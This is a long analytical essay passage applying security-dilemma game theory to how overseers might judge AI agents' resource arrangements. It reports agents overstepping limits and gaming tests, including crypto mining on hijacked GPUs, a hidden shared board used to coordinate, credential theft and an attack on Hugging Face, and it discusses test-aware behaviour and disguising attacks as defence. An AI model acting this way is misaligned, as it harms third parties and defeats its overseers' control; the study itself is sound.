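Computer espionage may be the closest real test of whether the arrangement of resources shows their purpose, since defenders and attackers use the same general-purpose machines. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that a state can have good defensive reasons for breaking into a rival's networks. The state can learn which tools the rival's hackers use and whom they plan to target, then prepare its own defences. One of his examples is an American operation against Chinese hackers that gave the United States this kind of information in advance.

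A state that wants the option of attacking in some future crisis also has to break in early, because finding a way in and learning how the target works can take months. A victim who discovers an intruder sees much the same thing whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare an attack. An intruder who came to watch could also quickly start to destroy, so even a correct judgment of its purpose might soon be out of date. In the terms of Jervis's table, Buchanan places cyber conflict among the situations where offensive and defensive postures look alike.

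In February 2024, American agencies and their foreign partners reached a more confident conclusion about Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to the agencies, work for the Chinese state. China denies this. According to CISA (2024), the American government's cyber defence agency, the group had broken into organisations mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, including some in Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. The agencies said that this choice of targets, together with the group's pattern of behaviour, did not fit ordinary espionage. They judged with "high confidence" that the hackers were putting themselves in position to disrupt or destroy services in a major crisis or conflict. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) published the same advisory.

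A water company, unlike a foreign ministry, has few secrets that a foreign government would want. It does have pumps and valves, and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, drew attention to the hackers' ability to reach operational technology, the equipment that controls such machinery. An inventory of the hackers' software would have been much less informative because, as CISA noted, they worked largely with tools already on their victims' networks.

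Volt Typhoon therefore counts in favour of using posture cues, especially which systems an agent can reach. Buchanan's argument remains strong for intrusions into an intelligence service or a hacking group, where a defender would find something useful, but it is weaker for intrusions into a waterworks. A judge could likewise ask what an AI agent that only wanted to protect itself or do its job would gain from each outside system it can enter.

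However, the agencies' inference does not distinguish attack from deterrence. A government might prepare to cut off an opponent's water supply because it plans a war, or because it hopes the threat will keep that opponent out of one. Both motives fit "a major crisis or conflict". The advisory also comes from one side of the rivalry, and the agencies may have had secret evidence as well. Outsiders cannot check the prediction unless the crisis comes.

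### An agent that took up mining

In one respect, the recorded AI cases are less relevant to the question than Volt Typhoon, because none involves rival agents building up resources over months while watching each other. The best-documented cases lasted days and took place inside or close to a developer's own systems. But they involve AI agents that acquired resources nobody had meant them to have.

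One of these agents was ROME, which a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training to write software and use tools. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's own training servers. They included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money, and attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the agent had taken graphics processors away from its training and opened a connection to an outside server. The researchers at first thought the violations were an ordinary break-in.

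ROME's developers supplied its compute, and it stayed where they had put it, so measures of concentration and survivability would have been the same before and after the mining began. The agent's reach and the kind of work the processors were doing did change, and the firewall detected signs of both in the network traffic. A monitor like the one Kimpson tested might also have detected the new work from the processors' power use.

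A judge could not have told from the mining or the outside connection what the resources were for. Money from mining could pay for backup servers or for an attack. The connection could have been a step towards either, or a by-product of training with no lasting aim behind it. Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the agent was not prompted to mine or to open the connection. This rules out a direct request as the explanation but doesn't establish another. The account is the developers' own, and neither they nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions.

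### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case is much larger. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the agents' full ability.

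*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the episode for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

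The agents mainly gathered access to other people's accounts and systems. OpenAI supplied their computing power, as it would for any test, but much of the rest came from people who didn't know their resources were being used. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, lists login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, including 14 in a single public dataset. The agents stored tools and more credentials in somebody's account on another company's storage platform. They also relayed traffic through a computing environment that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

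This arrangement would have confused anyone applying the simple hypothesis. If 1,200 agents had equal shares of the computing power, and each counted as a separate site, the concentration would be below 0.001. If they were grouped by the company that could switch them off, it would be 1.00. Most of their coordination also ran through one message board. The group was fragile too. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the runs ended at about the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not discover. Those runs included every central coordinator the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

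Some agents even took risks that a judge looking for self-protection would never expect. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the others. A judge who examined the agents one at a time would have seen many small, unremarkable holdings. The posture belonged to the group as a whole, so she would first have had to notice that the group existed.

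The agents also put their hardware to a new use without moving it. For two days most of them had worked on ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Early on 11 July one of them found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and after another repeated it, hundreds switched to the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in. By that afternoon about 60 percent of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face.

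### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

OpenAI staff saw some of the signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July another alarm led staff to an administrator-level break-in on an internal software store. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

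Each time, the responders had an innocent explanation that was in a sense true. Agents in ExploitGym are asked to behave like hackers, so its alarms would normally report scanning and break-ins. Israeli analysts had a similar reason to discount troops beside the canal in 1973, because there had been so many exercises. But in a normal test, the agents would not have reached into other people's systems. They were on the public internet by 8 July, and on 10 July one of them posted working Hugging Face credentials for the rest to use. An observer who treated either event as the decisive sign would have had between one and three days before the attack began.

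The next alarm OpenAI acted on came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

The cue may look more reliable in hindsight than it was. Judging its value would require knowing how often agents in such tests scanned networks or slipped onto the internet and then attacked nobody. This may have happened often. OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved, and it has since reviewed millions of records from training and testing. Those records could probably provide a count of the build-ups that led to no attack, which the military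 histories lack.

It was hard to tell what the agents were trying to do, even with their reasoning written out. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had never built that check, so an observer who knew exactly how the test worked would have seen no reason for the attack.

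The tasks were a stronger clue than the agents' resources. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Measuring the agents' resources would not have revealed this fact about their situation. The pattern also suggests a remedy, taking the impossible tasks out of the test. Because OpenAI could have done this, it had good reason to care why the agents acted as they did, just as a neighbour that could offer revolutionary France another route to safety had good reason to care why France was attacking.

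## Testing whether a defensive arrangement could be imitated

Ordinary business can make a harmless agent look like an attacker, but an agent that means to attack can also disguise itself by arranging its resources as a defender would. Egypt did something similar in 1973, when it passed off its preparations for war as another military exercise. The offensive realists whom Blagden discusses give this kind of imitation as a reason to distrust posture altogether. How far to accept their argument depends on what an attacker would gain by imitating a defender and what it would have to give up.

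### When imitation pays

Game theorists call a player's hidden purpose its *type*. The types *separate* when attackers and defenders choose different arrangements, so the judge can tell them apart. They *pool* when both choose the same arrangement, and the judge then learns nothing from it. For the types to separate, an attacker must lose more than it gains by copying the defenders' arrangement, and defenders must still want that arrangement despite its drawbacks.

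Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack is worth 100 to an agent. If the agent prepares openly, others oppose it and its chance of success is 0.3, so the attack is worth 30. If it instead imitates a defender and converts its holdings at the last moment, its victims are less ready and its chance of success is 0.6, so the attack is worth 60. Waiting reduces that by a tenth, to 54, and keeping up the defensive arrangement subtracts another 5, leaving 49. This is still more than 30, so the attacker will look like a defender.

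If conversion is slow enough for others to notice and oppose it, the chance of success returns to 0.3. After the same deductions, imitation is worth 22. The attacker does better by preparing openly, so a judge who sees a defensive arrangement has good reason to believe it is meant for defence.

A real observer will probably notice some conversions and miss others. If she notices a conversion in time with probability *q*, imitation is worth 49 − 27*q* to an attacker, which falls below 30 once *q* passes about 0.70. She can therefore make imitation unattractive without catching every conversion, but in this example catching half of them would not be enough.

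A high cost deters imitation less dependably than slow conversion does. To deter an attacker that can convert quickly, the defensive arrangement would have to cost more than 24, and a defender might not want one that costs so much. With a prize of 10,000, the cost would have to exceed 2,400. Slow conversion deters the attacker whatever the size of the prize, because it lowers the attacker's chance of winning. With the larger prize, open preparation is worth 3,000 to the attacker, and imitation with slow conversion is worth 2,695.

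### Conversion time against warning time

If an agent attacks as soon as it has converted, the warning time is the conversion time minus the time the observer takes to notice. Suppose she needs two hours to cut off the agent's access. If conversion takes six hours and she notices after one, she has five hours' warning, which is enough. If conversion takes ten minutes, as it did for the imaginary agent that needed 300 accelerators, she will be too late even if she notices at once.

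Better monitoring only helps overseers notice warning signs. Even if a power monitor like Kimpson's raises an alarm within seconds, somebody still has to read it, believe it and get permission to act. An overseer who notices a sign but explains it away, as OpenAI's on-call responders did in June, effectively has no warning.

Servers need almost no conversion to be used in an attack. The slow part of an attack through computer networks is often getting into the target, which Buchanan says can take months. An agent with no access to anyone else's systems may therefore have a long conversion time even if it keeps hundreds of servers idle, while an agent that already has access could attack within minutes. This inference depends on how quickly the agent can break in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about two days to do so.

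### Kydd's two-round game

In the invented example, only the attacker has a difficult choice. Defenders may face one too, because an arrangement that threatens nobody can leave its holder exposed. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied whether states can reassure each other despite that risk. His central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that they can if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

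Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile, and receives these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Benign player defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
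| **Hostile player defects** | 2 | 0 |

A benign player prefers to return cooperation, while a hostile player prefers to exploit it. Both types lose the same amount if they are exploited. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. *Trust*, written *t*, is the probability that the other player is benign.

They play twice. The payoffs in the first round are those in the table multiplied by a number *α*, so a small *α* means that the first round matters much less than the second. After the first round, each player sees what the other did and revises their trust. The outcome depends on *t* and *α*:

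- When trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, everyone cooperates at first. Benign players would trust the other side in the second round anyway, so hostile players wait until then to exploit them.
- When trust is low and the first-round stakes are high, everyone defects in both rounds, because benign players dare not take the risk.
- When trust and first-round stakes are both low, benign players cooperate at first and hostile players sometimes do. Cooperation is then a weak signal.
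- When trust is low and the stakes are intermediate, benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, so the types separate. If trust is higher, this takes higher stakes.

The payoffs show why there is always some intermediate range. Cooperating in the first round lowers a hostile player's payoff by *α* whatever the other player does, since it gets 1 instead of 2, or −1 instead of 0. In return, it may gain 2 in the second round if the other player is benign, an expected gain of 2*t*. It will therefore defect at once if *α* is at least 2*t*.

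A benign player has the same expected gain from being trusted, but the first round costs less. Cooperating loses *α* against a hostile player and gains *α* against a benign one, so the expected cost is *α*(1 − 2*t*). When *t* is below a half, the types separate if

$$2t \le \alpha \le \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

If trust is one third, *α* has to lie between about 0.67 and 2, and if trust is one tenth, between 0.20 and 0.25. If trust is a half or more, *α* has no upper limit. The range never disappears, but at low trust the players would need to set the stakes very precisely.

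Two AI agents might face a similar choice if each could get into the other's systems. They could first give up access to each other's backup servers for a month, then decide whether to give up access to the main ones. The first step would show very little if the backups held nothing of value, because an attacker would lose nothing by taking it. But if the backups held nearly everything, even a peaceful agent might refuse out of fear.

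### What people did when they played it

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money at Purdue University, yielding 8,046 observations. The computer paired players at random and showed each one their own type and the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, a half or two thirds. Second-round payoffs ran from zero to one dollar, and *α* ranged from 0.2 to 2. Between rounds, players guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and stated how sure they were.

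Cooperation became a better sign of benign intent as the stakes rose, as Kydd's reasoning implies. Benign players sent under 60 percent of all cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If about half the players were benign, a benign player was less than 1.5 times as likely as a hostile one to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and between five and six times as likely at the highest. But benign players also cooperated less often at high stakes, so pairs of them did best at intermediate stakes.

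Even there they did much worse than perfectly rational players would have. In theory, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. The highest cooperation rate for any single combination was 54 percent, and the highest for any value of *α*, with all levels of trust counted together, was just over 40 percent. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes.

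Many benign players were too cautious. When cooperating in the first round would have earned them more, given how the others were actually playing, they defected 43.4 percent of the time. With high trust and *α* at 0.6, a player could expect 91 cents from cooperating and 65 from defecting. Where cooperation should have been a reliable signal, defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players who cooperated.

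Yoder and Haynes accept that dislike of risk may explain some of this, but think many of the defectors were assuming the worst. They treat assuming the worst as a trait that only some people have. If so, a defensive agent can choose a convincing arrangement and still fail to reassure a judge who has that trait.

The results may not carry over to AI agents. An agent might calculate better than an undergraduate, or be more suspicious, as the language models that ran imaginary countries in Rivera and colleagues' study seemed to be. The students also had very little to lose. Cooperation was already a poor signal at the lowest stakes, where the second round was worth only five times as much as the first.

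### When a much larger prize lies ahead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a prize that could be far more than five times as large. They suppose that the United States may be about to develop AI powerful enough to give it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way in every kind of contest with other countries indefinitely. They are not at all sure that this is possible. But a rival might attack first if it feared this outcome, so the United States would want to show restraint even if it had no wish to harm the rival.

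In the model, the state about to gain the advantage is either restrained or aggressive. It can give up *m* as a signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If the rival holds back, the first state gains its advantage. An aggressive state can then use it to win *V*, while a restrained state has nothing to gain by using it.

If paying *m* would prevent the war, a restrained state will pay up to *c*. An aggressive state will pay up to *V* + *c*, because it avoids the same war and also gets the chance to dominate. Suppose that *c* is 20 and *V* is 100. Both types would pay 15 for the signal, but only the aggressive type would pay 50. The aggressive state will pay any amount that the restrained state will, so a cost that both types pay in full, whatever they do later, cannot separate them.

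Kydd reaches a more hopeful conclusion because his game assumes that both types gain equally from being trusted, but that the hostile type gives up more by showing restraint, since it passes up a chance to exploit the other side. In Patell and Guest's model, both types give up the same amount and the aggressive type gains more.

In the two-round game, whether first-round stakes can separate the types depends on the size of the later prize. Suppose a hostile player wins *W* instead of 2 by exploiting a benign one in the second round, and the other payoffs stay the same. To deter the hostile player from cooperating in the first round, *α* must now be at least *tW*, but a benign player will still accept no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). No first-round stakes can therefore separate the types if *W* is above 6 when trust is one third, or above 2.5 when trust is one tenth. Neither paper includes this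 calculation, but it suggests that when trust is low, a prize only moderately larger than Kydd's would defeat his method.

When trust is a half or more, high enough stakes in the first round would still work, but they would have to be roughly as large as the prize, which is permanent domination. It is hard to see how anyone could arrange stakes that high.

The prize explains only part of the disagreement. Under Patell and Guest's assumptions, a loss that falls equally on attackers and defenders doesn't work as a signal even when *V* is small. A signal works only if an attacker loses something that a defender doesn't, and that loss outweighs the attacker's later gain.

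Most AI agents probably can't expect to gain anything close to a decisive advantage. An agent competing for cheap server time might gain a few months' extra revenue by attacking a rival, but could lose more than that by passing up good opportunities to attack while imitating a defender. Agents with a good chance of near-absolute power would have the strongest reason to imitate a defender, so their defensive arrangements should reassure a judge least.

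Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases, where a rival doubts that the advantage is possible, that the other state will gain it, or that the other state would use it to destroy anyone. Some added reassurance might then prevent a war, even if it fell well short of proof.

### Four kinds of cost

To compare possible signals, Patell and Guest use a classification from Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, which sorts costs by when the sender pays them and whether they depend on what it does later:

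- The sender pays *sunk costs* now, whatever happens later. The price of building a military base abroad is one example.
- It pays *instalment costs* later, again whatever happens. The upkeep of the base is one.
- *Tied-hands costs* also come later, but only if the sender breaks its word. A government that breaks a public promise may lose its reputation, for instance.
- The sender pays *reducible costs* now but can recover them by keeping its word. A deposit with a third party would work like this.

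Real signals usually mix these kinds. Quek notes that moving troops, the standard example of a sunk cost, also makes victory more likely and may expose a government to criticism if it backs down.

Patell and Guest find that sunk and instalment costs cannot separate restrained states from aggressive ones in their model. Tied-hands and reducible costs usually can't either, unless the aggressive type fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears an early war. But they can make both types hold back, if attacking would cost at least as much as the prize is worth. The rival then still doesn't know which type it faces, but it no longer has much need to.

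It is difficult to make the penalty large enough. Voters and allies can punish a state for breaking a promise, but the state may stop caring about them once it has overwhelming power. Similarly, an AI agent with customers has a reputation to protect, but it might have little further use for customers if it could seize what it wants.

People may find costly signals more convincing than they should under this theory. In experiments, Quek found that all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, and that reducible costs did so even when low. He measured whether people believed the signals, not whether the signals deserved belief. His theory also mainly concerns threats to fight, where a sunk cost can show determination. A judge could still mistakenly trust an agent because it had spent a lot to look harmless.

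### Which posture cues would cost an attacker something

No source appears to have sorted posture cues in this way, so the classification below is an inference.

| Defensive-looking arrangement | Main kind of cost | What an attacker would give up by copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Sunk | Little, because it wants protection too |
| Dispersal | Sunk for the move, then instalments in rent and slower work | Little, if it can attack from many sites at once |
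| Long endurance | Sunk for batteries, instalments for upkeep | Little, because it may expect others to cut it off |
| Little surplus | Tied hands, if spare capacity is hard to buy quickly | The extra machines it would need for the attack |
| Narrow reach | Tied hands | Access that it would have to gain later, at some risk of discovery |
| Low readiness | Tied hands | Surprise, if conversion is slow and others can see it |
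| Dependence on keys held at its own sites | Sunk for the devices, tied hands for the dependence | The use of its machines elsewhere, unless it can replace the keys |
| Equipment that pays for itself only through ordinary work | Reducible | Whatever it has not yet earned back |

Hardening and dispersal, the main signs of a defensive purpose in the original hypothesis, are weak evidence of one. They may take a lot of resources, but an attacker would also benefit from much of that investment. Narrow reach and low readiness are more promising signs because they remove capabilities that an attacker needs and a defender can often do without. Some defenders, however, need reach for recovery or deterrence.

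The possibility that attackers will imitate defenders does little to weaken evidence of a planned attack, because defenders seldom have a reason to look like attackers. If an agent holds passwords to a power company's control system, that is about as worrying as it would be if attackers never imitated defenders.

Low readiness can also deter an attacker however large the prize, because conversion is slow. But this works only while others are still strong enough to oppose the agent. In the invented example, being noticed cut the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. If the agent waited until it had a 0.6 chance of success even against opposition, imitation would be worth 49 again, however slowly it converted. A judge should therefore ask how long others will be able to stop the agent, as well as how long the agent would take to convert.

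### When the purpose itself changes

All of this assumes that an agent's type stays the same. Patell and Guest call the possibility that it won't the "type shift problem". A restrained government may lose an election, or its leaders may want more as more comes within reach. If *p* is the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive, *c* the cost of a preventive war and *L* the rival's loss if the advantage is used against it, the rival has reason to hold back only if

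$$p \le \frac{c}{L}$$

With made-up values of 10 for *c* and 100 for *L*, a rival that cares only about these payoffs would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance of such a change, even if it fully believed the signal when the other state sent it.

An overseer with a working off switch loses much less by using it than a state loses by fighting a war. If she would lose 1 by switching off the agent and would still lose 100 in an attack, she has reason to switch it off once the chance of a change passes 1 percent. As in Saklakov's model, the risk of shutdown gives the agent a reason to resist, so the off switch also needs to be hard to resist.

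An AI agent's aims, or the aims that best predict what it does, could change much faster than a government's. The agent's owner may give it new instructions or replace the model that runs it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face changed direction within hours. If they had sent an honest signal on 10 July that they did not plan to attack the company, it would have been out of date the next day.

### Models that recognise a test

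Nobody appears to have published a case of an AI agent adopting a defensive posture to hide an offensive aim. The nearest evidence comes from tests of what models do and say. Several AI developers have reported that some of their models can tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave better when they do.

This gives a judge some reason to doubt that an agent's conduct under observation will match its conduct elsewhere, but it is only indirect evidence about posture. A test may last a few minutes, and the model usually gives up nothing by behaving well in it, so it resembles the first round of Kydd's game with *α* close to zero. To imitate a defensive posture, an agent might have to pay for extra sites and pass up useful access for months. A model that can behave well in a short test may be unable or unwilling to do that. Better behaviour in a test may also be unplanned, if training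 has made the model more cautious with prompts that look like tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model more careful, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking one.

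## Asking for arrangements that are costly to fake

Besides watching, the judge can ask the agent to rearrange its resources in a way that would hamper an attacker, and see whether it agrees. The company that runs the agent can order the change, and a cloud provider can make it a condition of the rental. A rival agent can only offer something in exchange.

An agent's reply to a request for such an arrangement is evidence of whether it is defensive or offensive. Suppose 80 in 100 defensive agents would agree and 40 in 100 offensive ones would (invented figures). Agreement would then halve the odds that the agent is offensive, and refusal would triple them. The arrangement itself may matter more than the reply, because if it really limits what the agent can do, it protects others even from an attacker that agreed only to look harmless.

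### What Gorbachev gave up

States have sometimes made such changes without waiting for a request. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced troop cuts. Richardson (2022) puts the number at 1.8 million men in *To what extent can states mitigate the impact of the security dilemma*. The cuts failed to reassure the United States because the Soviet Union was moving the money into intercontinental missiles. An agent that gave up half its servers and used the savings to buy undisclosed software flaws would be doing much the same.

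Gorbachev gave up more. He agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846, and in his 1988 speech he promised to cut 500,000 troops, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft, whatever the West did. The choice of forces mattered as well as the number. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* put the withdrawal at more than 40 percent of the Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe but only about a tenth of the troops. It suggested that the most important promise might be the removal of the landing and river-crossing units, which looked to NATO especially suited to attack.

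Even this did not convince everyone at once. According to an introduction to a National Intelligence Council memorandum on the withdrawals, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still have outnumbered NATO's, and some officials under the new president, George H. W. Bush, suspected a scheme to divide the United States from West Germany. The National Security Archive describes the Bush administration as reluctant to make even partial concessions to Gorbachev in return.

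Both Soviet cases come from Montgomery's *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (2006). Montgomery is less hopeful than Gorbachev's eventual success might suggest. He argues that a state usually has to make itself more vulnerable to prove that it only wants security. This is no easier in Jervis's safest situation, where offensive and defensive postures differ and defence has the advantage, because aggressive states will also buy defensive arms if those work best. A peaceful state then has to make very large concessions before others can tell it apart from an aggressive one. If attack has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive arms may not survive. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when offence and defence differ and neither has the advantage.

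An AI agent may find it easier than a state to give up means of attack without weakening its defence. Tanks help to defend a country as well as to invade one, but an agent can give up a password to somebody else's network and keep all the protections on its own. Doing so is dangerous mainly if the agent was relying on that access for retaliation or recovery.

### Four requests

The arrangements below are inferred from the military cases and from proposals for states. Nobody appears to have used any of them to test an AI agent's purpose.

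| Request | What it would prevent | What it costs a defensive agent | How a judge could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that work only inside a fixed network | Use of the machines or their programs anywhere else | Work stops if the network's keys are lost | Try to start a machine away from the network, and inspect the devices that hold the keys |
| Slow, visible conversion | An attack that begins before anyone can respond | Slower reactions to intruders and to sudden demand | Confirm that somebody other than the agent enforces the delay |
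| Outside custody of part of the holdings | Nothing directly, but an attacker would lose its deposit | Dependence on the custodian's honesty and competence | Have the custodian count the machines and practise cutting them off |
| Verified limits on reach | Direct access to systems that are not on an approved list | Lost business, and less ability to pursue intruders | Test blocked connections, and ask the owners of outside systems which accounts the agent holds |

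Several of these ideas resemble what Patell and Guest propose for the United States. They call the strongest versions speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

One of Patell and Guest's proposals is the *active shield*, a weapon with built-in limits that stop its owner from using it to attack first. The shield might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. A simpler kind would use geofencing, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, much as Unterseher's spiders lose their power outside the web. Patell and Guest think geofencing would be harder to fool, because it is easier to establish where a weapon is than who started a war.

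An agent could approximate geofencing by making its servers depend on keys stored in devices at its own sites, but this would make the agent more fragile. If every machine of the imaginary twenty-site agent needed a device at one particular site, the agent's chance of keeping half its machines would fall from 0.98 to 0.69. A spare device at a second site would raise that chance to 0.90, but would also give the judge another device to inspect.

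Active shields don't reassure others if the owner has plenty of other weapons or can secretly build more. This is a serious weakness when the owner is an AI agent, because an agent whose thousand servers are all locked to one network can rent another thousand that aren't. It may also be able to rewrite its programs so that they no longer need the keys.

Slow conversion worked well for warships. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the interwar naval treaties succeeded without inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see them. The same governments reached no agreement on aircraft or land forces, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft and a country with conscription could expand its army fast.

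Servers are more like the aircraft factories than the shipyards, but a provider could slow their conversion. For example, it could make the agent wait a day before moving more than a tenth of its machines to new work, and tell the judge when the wait begins. The provider has to enforce the delay, because an agent that takes a day to convert in a drill may need only ten minutes when it means to attack. An attacker could still move slightly less than a tenth each day, so the limit should count all the changes in a month. Honest agents will also want an exception for emergencies, which an attacker could exploit by staging one.

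### Deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest suggest a form of outside custody called *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the owner forfeits by breaking a promise. But an aggressive owner could wait until the deposit is returned and then attack, so Patell and Guest favour a deposit that the owner can use but never gets back. For example, a state could keep many of its AI chips in another country and run them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them.

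The right size for a deposit depends on how reliably the custodian would act. The attack in the earlier invented example had a 0.6 chance of winning 100, so it was worth 60 on average. If the custodian is certain to destroy the deposit when an attack begins, a deposit above 60 will deter the agent. If the custodian acts in time in only three cases out of four, the deposit has to exceed 80. If a successful attacker can also take its deposit back, it risks losing the deposit only when the attack fails, so the deposit has to exceed 200.

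Patell and Guest worry about this kind of theft, although the attacker would have to strike the custodian and the victim at the same time. They also point out that AI could make a state so rich that a deposit which looks enormous today would hardly matter to it.

Another of their proposals, *automatic degradation*, replaces the custodian with a mechanism. For example, a switch might cut the power to important military data centres if it detected that their owner had attacked first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a partly similar rule. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

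An automatic mechanism removes the risk that someone will back down from responding to an attack, but it can be triggered by mistake. If evidence of an attack would switch off an agent's servers, a rival has a reason to forge that evidence. Someone could hold an override for false alarms, though a sufficiently powerful attacker might get control of it.

### How limits on reach fail

Limiting what an agent can reach is probably the easiest of the four requests to carry out, because a provider can do it with ordinary network controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around such limits, partly by relaying traffic through a cloud customer's machines. An approved address is therefore safe only if the agent cannot use the machine at that address to reach somewhere else.

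A narrow list also doesn't protect the systems on it. An agent that manages a hospital's records needs access to them, and could destroy them without contacting a forbidden address. The judge can ask that the agent's access be read-only where the work allows it.

### When proof gives away the hiding place

Dispersal often protects an agent because nobody else knows where everything is. If an agent keeps backups at 20 of 1,000 possible sites, and a rival can destroy any 20 sites, the rival will probably hit no backups by guessing. But if the agent hands over a map to prove its intentions are defensive, the rival can destroy all 20 backups.

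Coe and Vaynman think this kind of problem is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. The watcher needs enough information to catch cheating, but if it learns too much it may prefer to attack. In each period a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability *λ*, and monitoring detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total benefit of an agreement to both sides, *k* the cost of trying to arm, and *G* what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with its position if the watcher catches and punishes it. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, an agreement can keep the first state honest only if

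$$\bigl(\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)\bigr)S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The left side is the benefit the state could lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered. In the model, everyone notices a successful attempt. With made-up values of 10 for *S*, 60 for *G*, 1 for *k* and 0.1 for *λ*, monitoring must catch at least 44 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If *λ* rises to 0.15 and nothing else changes, it must catch about 76 percent.

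Monitoring also has an upper limit. Suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch more than 60 percent would reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not in the second. If an AI agent can quickly convert its resources to attack, others need to monitor it more closely. If a defensive agent relies on hiding, it can safely allow less monitoring.

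Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors therefore had to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

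Iraq obstructed inspections mainly at these places, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman believe that safe inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That is hard to establish, because the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam and might have found another reason to fight. The case is better evidence that a government with no weapons to hide may still refuse inspection.

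Sometimes a better-designed inspection solves the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

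### Separating the signal from the secret

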